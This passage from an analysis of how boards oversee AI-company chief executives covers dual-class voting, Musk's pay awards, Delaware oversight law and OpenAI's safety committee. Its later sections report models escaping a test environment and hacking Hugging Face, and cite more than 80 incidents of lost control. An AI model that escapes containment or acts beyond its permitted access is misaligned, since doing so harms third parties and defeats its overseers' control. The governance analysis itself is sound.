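One Meta shareholder called for an annual vote on executives' pay, complaining in PRI's *Annual Vote Regarding Executive Pay at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* that Zuckerberg votes all his shares in favour of that pay and that the next vote is not until 2028. Other proposals asked Meta to publish results for each class of shares, which would help show how outside investors voted, and to end unequal voting rights. Meta's board opposed all of these, arguing that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term and that the board already provides independent oversight. According to Barchart, shareholders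 rejected the outside investors' proposals at the 2026 meeting, an outcome that was certain if Zuckerberg voted against them.

### A chief executive who must agree to his own dismissal

Meta's directors could still vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. He would probably return once he had elected new directors, but he would have to remove the old ones openly, and investors, staff and regulators would ask why.

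SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Elon Musk, because only holders of Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chair or from the board, and he owns most of those shares. Overseers of several pension funds objected in a letter that he can be fired only if he votes against himself (Fortune, 2026). Wang and Binnie report that boards normally keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive even where a founder has extra votes. Lucian Bebchuk, who developed managerial power theory with Jesse Fried, called the SpaceX provision "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

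Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board, and they can act in writing without a meeting or notice. Musk could therefore replace most of his directors by signing a document.

Other shareholders would find it hard to take the matter to court. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws require anyone who sues on the company's behalf to hold at least 3% of its shares, alone or in a group. At the $135 offer price, 3% was worth about $53 billion. The shareholders would also have to show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law, and would give up the right to a jury.

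### What directors can still do

In Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, even a controlling shareholder needs the board's approval for a merger, an issue of new shares or a change to the charter. Directors who refuse can delay the plan at least until the controller replaces them. If he replaces them for refusing a deal that benefits him personally, other shareholders will have good evidence for a lawsuit.

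The release of an AI model isn't on that list. Directors who want a say in it have to adopt a rule requiring managers to bring them the decision first, but a chief executive who controls the votes can elect directors who will repeal that rule.

When a controlling shareholder has a personal interest in a deal, the board can have a special committee of directors without such an interest negotiate it. Facebook, as Meta was then called, tried this in 2016. Zuckerberg wanted to give away most of his shares without giving up control, so the company planned to issue new non-voting shares. A committee of three outside directors negotiated with him on behalf of the other shareholders. According to filings in the lawsuit that followed, one of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, texted Zuckerberg during the talks about how his arguments were being received. The committee approved the plan, but Facebook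 dropped it in September 2017, shortly before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify.

The shareholders' lawsuit did what the committee had failed to do. Andreessen is still a Meta director, and the company still classes him as independent. Susan Desmond-Hellmann, who also served on the committee, is now on both of OpenAI's boards. The Class F share held by Anthropic's founders has since given them roughly what Zuckerberg wanted.

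Directors can also resign and explain why. Under American securities rules, a listed company must report within four business days if a director leaves over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and must publish any letter the director writes about it. A letter about a concealed safety test would reach regulators, journalists and the company's engineers. But a director can resign only once, and the chief executive then fills the seat. Directors must also keep the company's secrets, so the letter might have to leave out the test results.

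Several directors resigning together would put more pressure on the chief executive than one resigning alone. Even a controlled company needs an audit committee of independent directors to stay listed on the stock exchange. SpaceX expected to go public with two people on its audit committee, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson, and to add a third within a year. If both resigned over the same dispute, Musk would have to persuade new outsiders to vouch for the accounts.

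### How companies with unequal votes behave

Arrangements like these are becoming common. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's count that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors who dislike the arrangement often buy the shares anyway, because the companies they most want to invest in have it.

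Technology companies with unequal votes do well in Ritter's figures on share returns, but research on how managers use their extra votes is less favourable. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) compared companies by the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more and more often made acquisitions that destroyed value, and shareholders got less value from the company's cash and investments. This is consistent with people being less careful with money that mostly belongs to others. Zuckerberg, for example, bears about 13 cents of each dollar that Meta wastes.

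The two sets of findings can both be true, because a company with a brilliant founder may beat the market and still waste more than it would under a stricter board. The benefits may also fade. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that investors valued dual-class companies more highly than similar ones when they listed, but that this premium disappeared over the following years. Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004, and his extra votes have no expiry date.

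### What directors are paid

Directors also have their own pay to consider, and Tesla, Musk's car company, is an extreme case. A Detroit pension fund sued Tesla's directors, accusing them of overpaying themselves between 2017 and 2020, mostly in stock options. In 2023 the directors denied wrongdoing but agreed to return cash, shares and options worth about $735 million and to take no pay for three years. Even one year's share of that sum was far more than directors of large companies usually earn.

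Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, made about $280 million by selling some of her options in 2021 and 2022, and testified that the money was life-changing. Bebchuk and Fried had worried about directors with a comfortable fee to lose, and Denholm had far more to lose. Her pay came in options on Tesla's shares, so it gave her, like a shareholder, a strong reason to care whether the company did well, but it also made it harder for her to leave.

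Brick, Palmon and Wald (2006), in *CEO Compensation, Director Compensation, and Firm Performance*, studied many American companies and found that those that paid their directors more also paid their chief executives more, even after allowing for size and other differences. Companies that paid both more than the study's model predicted did worse afterwards, and Brick and colleagues concluded that directors and chief executives were probably doing each other favours. If the companies had instead been paying for abler people because they were harder to run, the extra pay should have led to good results. The study can't show whether directors or chief executives started the favours, and measures of a company's complexity are never complete.

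Meta pays its directors well, but not on Tesla's scale. In 2025 most directors who served the whole year earned between $500,000 and $650,000, and those who had recently joined earned over $1.5 million because they received a first grant of shares. The company caps a director's pay at $1 million a year, or $2 million in the first year. Even the maximum is a small sum to Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, or John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, so they can afford to lose their pay if they disagree with Zuckerberg.

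The directors may still not want to. Five of Zuckerberg's eleven fellow directors, including Collison, co-founded organisations, and they may sympathise with a founder who wants little interference. Another director, Dina Powell McCormick, left the board in December 2025 and now works for him as a senior manager. A director who hopes for a similar job has a reason to please him, and outsiders cannot easily tell which directors have that hope.

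### The $56 billion award

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, owned a lot of the company but did not control most of the votes. In January 2018 Tesla's directors approved a pay plan that would make him much richer if the company grew. Under the terms described in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025), Musk received options in twelve parts, each on 1% of Tesla's shares. He earned each part when the company reached a target for its market value and another for its operations. Shareholders other than Musk approved the plan, and Tesla had met every target by early 2023.

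Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued, arguing that Musk controlled the company and had made the board overpay him. After a trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick agreed in January 2024. Paul, Weiss explain that she found Musk had controlled this transaction, even though he did not hold a majority of the votes. He and the directors therefore had to prove that the plan was entirely fair to Tesla, both in how they reached it and in what it cost. She cancelled the plan because they could not prove this.

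McCormick's reasoning is relevant to chief executives who are already rich. Musk owned about 22% of Tesla in 2018. Each part of the award required the company's value to rise by $50 billion, which would have made his existing shares worth about $11 billion more. He therefore already had a strong reason to make Tesla grow, and he had given no sign that he would leave. The directors never seriously considered whether they needed to pay him anything more. McCormick found that several of them had close personal or financial ties to him, and that they had worked with him on the plan when they should have bargained against him.

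Tesla's defenders could reply that shareholders approved the plan and then became much richer under it. The board formed a special committee and put the same award to shareholders again in June 2024 (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission of Elon Musk’s 2018*). Shareholders approved it again, but McCormick did not change her judgment.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025 and gave Tornetta $1 in damages. According to Simpson Thacher (2025), the court had three reasons: it could not put everyone back where they had been in 2018, because Musk had already done six years' work; the growth in his existing shares was not payment for that work; and leaving him unpaid would have been inequitable. The options were by then worth more than $100 billion, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*.

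The higher court did not decide whether Musk had controlled the transaction or whether the plan was fair. Its judges had "varying views on the liability determination" (quoted in O'Connell, 2025) and agreed only that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy. McCormick's criticism of the board therefore stands, though without the higher court's endorsement, and Musk has his options. Her argument that the shares a chief executive already owns may give him all the incentive he needs also still holds. But directors have to make that argument before they approve a pay plan, because a court cannot treat those shares as his wages after he has done the work.

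Shareholders like Tornetta are also less likely to be able to sue. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award* (Sherman and Neely, 2025) reports that the 2024 judgment encouraged companies to leave Delaware. Tesla moved to Texas and, like SpaceX, adopted a 3% ownership threshold for such lawsuits.

### When pay buys votes

In early 2024, while the case was going on, Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. Otherwise, he wrote, "I would prefer to build products outside of Tesla". *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes the post. He had already founded xAI, so he could carry out this threat.

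In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a new pay award that could raise Elon Musk's stake from about 13% to about 25%. The award would be worth around $1 trillion if Tesla met every target, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, had warned shareholders that Musk might leave if they rejected it.

This resembles the bargain that Hermalin and Weisbach described, except that Musk wanted extra votes rather than a friendlier board. But the directors also had some power, since only they could propose what he wanted. They could have asked for major concessions in return, such as a promise to keep his AI work at Tesla or a truly independent committee to oversee it.

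Musk said he wanted enough votes at Tesla to be influential but "not so much that I can't be overturned". At SpaceX he has far more votes than that, partly through his pay. In January 2026 its board granted him a billion Class B shares, which he will earn only if the company reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. In March it granted him another 302 million, which depend on market value and on enormous data centres away from Earth. He can already vote all of these shares, which carry 13 billion votes, compared with 7.4 billion for all the Class A shares together.

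A performance award is meant to withhold something until the chief executive delivers. SpaceX's directors made Elon Musk wait for the money in his award but gave him the votes up front. Two of the three members of the new committee that will oversee his pay, Ira Ehrenpreis and Antonio Gracias, sat on the Tesla committee that handled his 2018 award. SpaceX describes Ehrenpreis as independent. It does not describe Gracias that way, and as a controlled company it does not have to.

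### Altman's missing equity

Sam Altman's position is almost the reverse of Musk's. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the nonprofit's tax return shows that it paid him about $76,000 that year. The directors discussed giving him shares in 2024, but the press reported that he received none in the October 2025 restructuring. Because OpenAI is unlisted, it would not have to announce a later grant, so outsiders cannot be sure that he still has none. If it listed its shares, it would have to disclose his holdings in a prospectus.

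OpenAI's chief executive holds no shares in the company, so he gains nothing directly when it releases a model early. But the board also cannot reward him with a bigger stake or withhold his next grant, and he has large investments elsewhere, including in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it.

The usual answer to such a conflict is recusal, which means the person with the interest takes no part in the decision. When OpenAI agreed in 2024 to use content from the discussion website Reddit, Altman and his funds owned nearly 9% of Reddit. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. This is how recusal should work, although the chief operating officer still reported to Altman.

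A chief executive who recuses himself from a vote can still shape the decisions that lead to it. In an invented example, the chief executive of an AI company owns 10% of an electricity company worth $5 billion. He decides that the AI company must double its data centres, and his staff conclude that it needs a long contract with an electricity supplier. They choose the one he partly owns. He leaves the room while the directors vote, and the contract raises the supplier's value by 40%, or $2 billion, of which he gains $200 million. Nobody broke a rule, but he set the plan that made the contract necessary, and the people who compared the suppliers depend on him for their jobs.

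If his AI company overpays for the electricity by $300 million, he loses nothing, because he has no shares in it. With a 1% stake he would lose $3 million, which is still small compared with the $200 million. An equity grant would therefore not remove the conflict, and it would give him a new reason to put revenue ahead of safety. The board would do better to make him sell the outside investments, or hand them to a trustee he can't instruct, and to have directors with their own advisers examine any plan that would greatly benefit those investments.

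Directors also need to know what Sam Altman owns to tell when he should recuse himself. Helen Toner complained that the old board did not know he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and this matters even if he never made any money from it.

### Amodei's shares

Dario Amodei has an ordinary financial interest in his company. Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which would put each founder's stake at about 1.4%. If a delay to a new model cut Anthropic's value by $50 billion, Amodei would lose about $700 million on paper.

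Once he had given away the 80% he has pledged, his own loss would be about $140 million. But a lower share price would also shrink his donations, and someone who plans to give away most of his wealth may care as much about what those donations could do as about his own money. The pledge therefore weakens his personal motive to rush more than his charitable one.

Unlike Altman, Amodei owns shares in the company he runs, so his board can see his main financial interest. The board could stop granting him more shares, but that would hardly affect his wealth or his vote in Founder LLC.

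### Would any of them change course to protect their pay?

Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, with no bonus and no new shares, although Meta pays for his security. Musk's salary at SpaceX is $54,080. Neither would delay a model to keep his salary, and probably neither would Altman or Amodei. The value of the shares they own could influence them, but investors set that value, and a profitable release will usually raise it. A board that wants to slow such a release therefore has to work against the founder's interest as a shareholder.

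Musk's dealings with Tesla suggest that he values control more than money, so a board might have more influence if it bargains over votes rather than pay. It can do this only before the chief executive has the votes. SpaceX's directors have already given away the votes they could have bargained with, and Zuckerberg had control of Meta's votes before most of its current directors joined.

Pay can still influence the executives below the chief executive. According to ICCR (2026), investors who hold over $800 million of Meta's shares asked the company in 2026 to study linking executives' pay to child safety, after a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety. Such a link would not affect Meta's chief executive, who is paid $1 a year, but it could matter to the managers who run its products and earn bonuses and shares each year. An AI developer could also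 link pay to safety for those who run its safety tests.

At SpaceX, though, Musk has had the main say over what the other senior executives earn. The new pay committee will take over these decisions but will consult him, so an executive who wants to warn the directors about a dangerous model still has to consider what Musk might tell the committee afterwards.

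## Can directors learn enough, soon enough, to overrule a chief executive on safety?

Directors of an AI developer need warnings from its staff more than most directors do, because they have few other ways to learn that a model is dangerous. They can follow profits through audited accounts and, at a listed company, through a share price that outsiders help to set, but there is no market price for how well the company tests its models.

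Directors learn little about whether a chief executive is careful by waiting for results, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose each release carries a 2% risk of a serious accident under a careful chief executive and a 6% risk under a careless one. A director who thinks the two equally likely sees five releases pass without an accident. The chance of that is about 90% under the careful chief executive and 73% under the careless one, so the director should now think it about 55% likely that the chief executive is careful, up from 50%.

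Directors have to judge the work that goes into a release, such as the tests, the safeguards, and what staff do when something goes wrong. Managers run that work and write the reports about it. Even an honest summary can mislead, since "no critical findings" means little to a director who doesn't know what the testers looked for.

Models also change between board meetings, because developers keep training them and give them new tools. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2026, thinks these changes could become much harder to follow. He wrote that if AI systems take over AI research completely, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade or so. A committee that met every three months would meet only twice in that time, and most of its members would have other jobs.

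### Where outside directors help

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, tested how much the value of outside directors depends on what they can find out. Like Guo and Masulis, they used the listing rules that forced some companies to add outside directors. They estimated how easily an outsider could learn about a company from how many analysts forecast its profits, how closely the forecasts agreed, and how accurate they were.

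Companies that were easy for outsiders to learn about performed better after they added outside directors, while those that were hard to learn about performed worse. The average company therefore gained little, which may help explain why so many studies find no link between independent boards and profits.

The study measured financial performance, so it can't be applied directly to safety. By its measure, Meta would probably count as easy to learn about because many analysts follow it, but they forecast its profits, not what its next model might do. The result is still a reason for caution about boards full of distinguished outsiders. An AI developer could respond by adding insiders, who would know more but would report to the chief executive. Making information easier for the outsiders to get is a better answer, particularly if a chief executive tells a strict board less, as in Adams and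 Ferreira's model.

### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system for informing them of lawbreaking. Chancellor William Allen stated this rule in a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. He also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

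In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors can breach their duty of oversight by completely failing to set up a reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its reports. Both count as bad faith, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages, although it can when they are merely careless.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it a little easier to sue directors for failing to oversee a company. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received warnings about contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. It held that unsafe ice cream was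 the most important risk for a company that made only ice cream, and that the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves. Blue Bell replied that it had to follow food safety regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court thought neither was a substitute for a system that brought safety problems to the directors.

The 2021 Boeing ruling extended this reasoning to aircraft. Two 737 MAX planes had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. On the facts alleged, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for the safety of its planes, did not regularly discuss safety, and had no means of receiving employees' safety complaints. She also let the shareholders argue that the directors had ignored the warning of the first crash by treating it largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5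 million, which their insurers paid. Neither ruling followed a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Directors can satisfy the law with a fairly poor reporting system. Russian hackers corrupted software made by SolarWinds and used it to enter customers' networks, an attack that became public in 2020. Shareholders sued, complaining that a board committee responsible for cybersecurity had received a briefing and then not discussed the subject with the full board for well over a year. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022 because the directors had a reporting system, even if it worked badly, and the harm came from criminals rather than from SolarWinds breaking the law.

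An AI developer with a safety committee that meets and takes minutes would probably pass the first part of the test too. Under the second part, shareholders would have to show that the directors knew about a danger and ignored it. This gives directors a reason to avoid hearing warnings, because they run less legal risk from one they never receive than from one they dismiss. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's partly corrects this by requiring senior officers to pass on warnings about the parts of the business they run.

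California has also made some safety failures illegal, which makes them easier to use in a Caremark claim. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. OpenAI's plan is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the commitments in this plan, but that the commitments are weaker than its older internal rules and mostly cover models used outside the company.

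### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

Those older rules are in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the SSC oversees these decisions. According to Stokel-Walker, Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The SSC can then require more safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

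A release therefore goes ahead unless the committee steps in. Suppose the advisers recommend another month of tests and the chief executive rejects the advice. The committee may see nothing to question if it receives only her decision and a summary of the safeguards. If it also receives the advisers' recommendation itself, it can see that they disagreed with her and ask why.

The framework is out of date. Not For Private Gain notes that it doesn't mention OpenAI's restructuring or the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for models with critical capabilities, the most dangerous level, before any model reached that level. But it rated a model called Astra critical for hacking ability while the old framework was still in force. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the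 document. In November, Stokel-Walker still described the same division of roles, in which advisers recommend and the chief executive decides.

The best evidence of how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain quotes his May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, and that those requests had themselves caused delays. He also said that management had not resisted.

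This is sworn testimony, and it is more evidence than anyone has made public for Anthropic's trust. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and OpenAI has not said which models it delayed, for how long or why. A delay could mean a week to finish paperwork or three months to repair a dangerous flaw. The lack of resistance may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much. The requests for data are more encouraging, because a committee that won't finish its review until it gets an answer can put strong pressure on a company that wants to launch.

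### What the committee heard about the Hugging Face intrusion

The power to halt a release is little help if the danger arises before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate precautions for research, use inside the company, and release to customers. OpenAI's most serious known accident happened during research. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two models involved was for internal research only.

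OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed the models reaching the open internet by 26 May. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (2026). By then, Hugging Face had already announced that somebody had attacked it.

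Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. If nobody had, OpenAI's reporting system failed in much the way Blue Bell's allegedly did. If the committee did know, it apparently did not use its authority to ask for the tests to stop, which would be a failure of judgment.

More is known about the weeks after the incident. By late July, a spokesperson said OpenAI was reviewing it "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, 2026). The committee's oversight could mean choosing and questioning the investigators, or only reading what they wrote.

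The early signs were harder for OpenAI's managers to interpret in May than they are now. The company conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". A rule that managers must report important incidents to the committee would not have been enough, because staff cannot pass on a warning they have not recognised. A better rule would name the event, for instance by requiring a report within 48 hours whenever a model gets out of its test environment. Under that rule, the committee would have heard by 28 May.

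California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its models during tests. OpenAI had acknowledged these incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the case. The OpenAI Foundation is a defendant, so the lawsuit may eventually reveal how many of the incidents the foundation's directors knew about.

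### A committee without known staff

Someone has to read such reports and decide which ones deserve a director's attention. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had not appointed its own chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny that the nonprofit oversees the company, but he did not mention that role.

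The for-profit company has promised to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The promise is valuable, but it leaves the committee dependent on the company it oversees. An engineer lent to the committee for six months may be reluctant to criticize the company that decides her next promotion.

Paul Christiano's appointment helps, because he has spent years on AI safety research and can read a test report without needing a manager to explain it. He wrote that the other committee members took the risks seriously, but also that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet apply that standard to the committee's own work. One expert director can ask much better questions, but he can't read the records of dozens of incidents in his spare time.

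### Three dismissed researchers

A committee without staff has to rely on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company suspected them of leaking secret model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and had found that some of them used disappearing messages. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

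Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's rules as they stood at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, and says OpenAI was writing its policies for that work as it went along. Balesni says he had discussed his contacts with other companies with board members and senior executives. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because OpenAI's IT staff had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and says she reported it within minutes.

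They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and to state clearly how employees may deal with outside safety organisations. They also asked it not to build models that are harder to monitor. Researchers can often follow a current model's reasoning because the model writes it out, and the three feared that new designs would make this impossible.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers have an interest in defending themselves, and Hindustan Times reports that they never received a written explanation of what information they supposedly mishandled. An AI developer has good reasons to guard its designs. The dispute also concerned contact with people outside OpenAI, and the letter does not claim that anyone lost a job for talking to a director.

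But that distinction may not reassure an engineer who is deciding whether to write to Kolter. Korbak and others warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That is hard to verify, and the evidence is mixed. According to the letter, 394 employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development, so many had recently been willing to take a public position. Wang wrote that OpenAI's leaders were saying they strongly agreed with the letter, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. However, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati were anxious to stay hidden when they gave the board evidence against Altman in 2023, even though both were very senior and had more protection than junior employees do.

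### Anthropic's committee

The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he is used to testing a product at length before anyone is allowed to sell it. Unlike Kolter and Christiano, neither has a background in AI research.

OpenAI's committee also has clearer powers. Two attorneys general secured its right to halt a release, and OpenAI would break a written commitment if it ignored the committee. KSL names the members of Anthropic's committee but not its powers. That committee may be just as strong in practice, since Anthropic's directors can give it whatever authority they like, but they can also withdraw that authority without anyone else's approval.

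Anthropic has had a better rule about timing. Under the 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, the chief executive and one other officer decided whether to proceed with a model after its capability tests. Before acting, they had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the underlying report and any feedback on it. Directors therefore received the evidence as well as the conclusion, but the policy did not give them a vote on the decision.

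### Getting information past the chief executive

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that developers set up a team of internal auditors, as large companies in other industries usually do. These auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board rather than to the managers who run those controls. At an AI developer, they could verify whether staff had run the tests described in a safety report, and whether anyone had followed up after a model escaped from a test environment. Employees could also bring concerns to the auditors. Schuett admits that internal auditors slow things down, that managers can win them over, and that they are useful only if they are skilled enough to spot bad practice.

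Internal audit has a good record against financial misreporting. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) found that companies with better internal auditors manipulated their reported profits less, though this may be because well-run companies hire better auditors. At WorldCom in 2002, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone her work, but she went to the chair of the board's audit committee, and the board dismissed him within weeks.

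Cooper could compare WorldCom's books with settled accounting rules. Nobody has equally settled rules for deciding whether a model is safe, so an internal auditor at an AI developer would be better at checking whether managers had done what they said than at judging whether that was enough to make the model safe. Such checks would still be valuable. Murati's most specific complaint about Altman was that he had misreported what OpenAI's lawyers had said about a safety review, and an auditor could have checked that simply by calling the lawyers.

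The committee's own staff could go further by repeating a test or questioning its design, as the outside engineer did at the pump company. There is little systematic evidence on how well such staff work, but the case for them at OpenAI is strong because there have been many incidents and nobody is known to be sorting through them. They would need access to the models, and a budget and career prospects that management could not threaten.

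Separate lawyers would help less with the information problem. They could tell the SSC how far its powers go, and could have reviewed the researchers' dismissals independently if the committee had asked. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel. But lawyers depend on the facts their clients give them, and they cannot make a director independent. Facebook's special committee had its own legal and financial advisers in 2016, but one of its members still texted Mark Zuckerberg during the negotiations.

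Direct contact with employees has the best evidence behind it. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting channels later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. More complaints usually meant that staff trusted the channel, not that the company behaved worse. This is a correlation, but two cases support it. OpenAI's directors heard the evidence against Altman in 2023 from two of his senior colleagues, and Boeing allegedly had no route for employees' safety complaints to reach the board.

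California's law already requires part of this. Large developers must let employees who work on serious risks report them anonymously. They must also share the reports with directors at least once a quarter, but not with any director or officer whom a report accuses. That protects the employee better than a private message to a director would. But a report that arrives just after one quarterly update could wait about three months for the next, twice the time between the first reported escape and the intrusion at Hugging Face.

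A company can also weaken such a channel by controlling who uses it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside. If an employee approaches one of them, Apollo Research, without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Directors who accepted a similar condition would hear mainly from people management expected them to meet.

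All these remedies rely on the directors to notice a problem and intervene. OpenAI has suggested a way to reverse this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any training run of the kind used for its most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. Managers would write the documents, but if the SSC's own staff had to check each one before training could continue, a chief executive who withheld information from the directors would only delay her own company's training.

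## How do boards compare with outside bodies as a check on the chief executive?

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman if enough of them agreed, but most of them joined after he became chief executive, and several do business with his company. California's voters elect the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, but he can't dismiss Altman, and he opened his investigation only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

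Most outside bodies are chosen by someone other than the chief executive, but they usually see less than a board is entitled to see. They can fine a company or take it to court, but they can't replace its chief executive.

Regulators occasionally threaten a chief executive's job. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, accused Elon Musk of misleading investors by tweeting that he had the money to take Tesla private, and asked a court to bar him from running any listed company. Under a settlement, Musk and Tesla paid $20 million each, Tesla added two independent directors, and Musk gave up the chair for at least three years but remained chief executive. The settlement also required Tesla to approve some of his tweets in advance. Within five months the SEC went back to court, alleging that he had posted one without approval.

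### Attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so they have more power over OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, than over Anthropic or Meta. New York's attorney general used this power against the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights nonprofit whose chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, had spent its money on private flights and other luxuries. The board stood by him, but the attorney general sued in 2020 and asked for his removal. He resigned in January 2024, days before the trial, and a judge later barred him from paid positions at the association for ten years.

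That case took more than three years. LaPierre ran the nonprofit itself, whereas Altman runs a company that a nonprofit controls, so an attorney general would probably find it easier to ask a court to make the OpenAI Foundation's directors use their powers than to ask for his removal.

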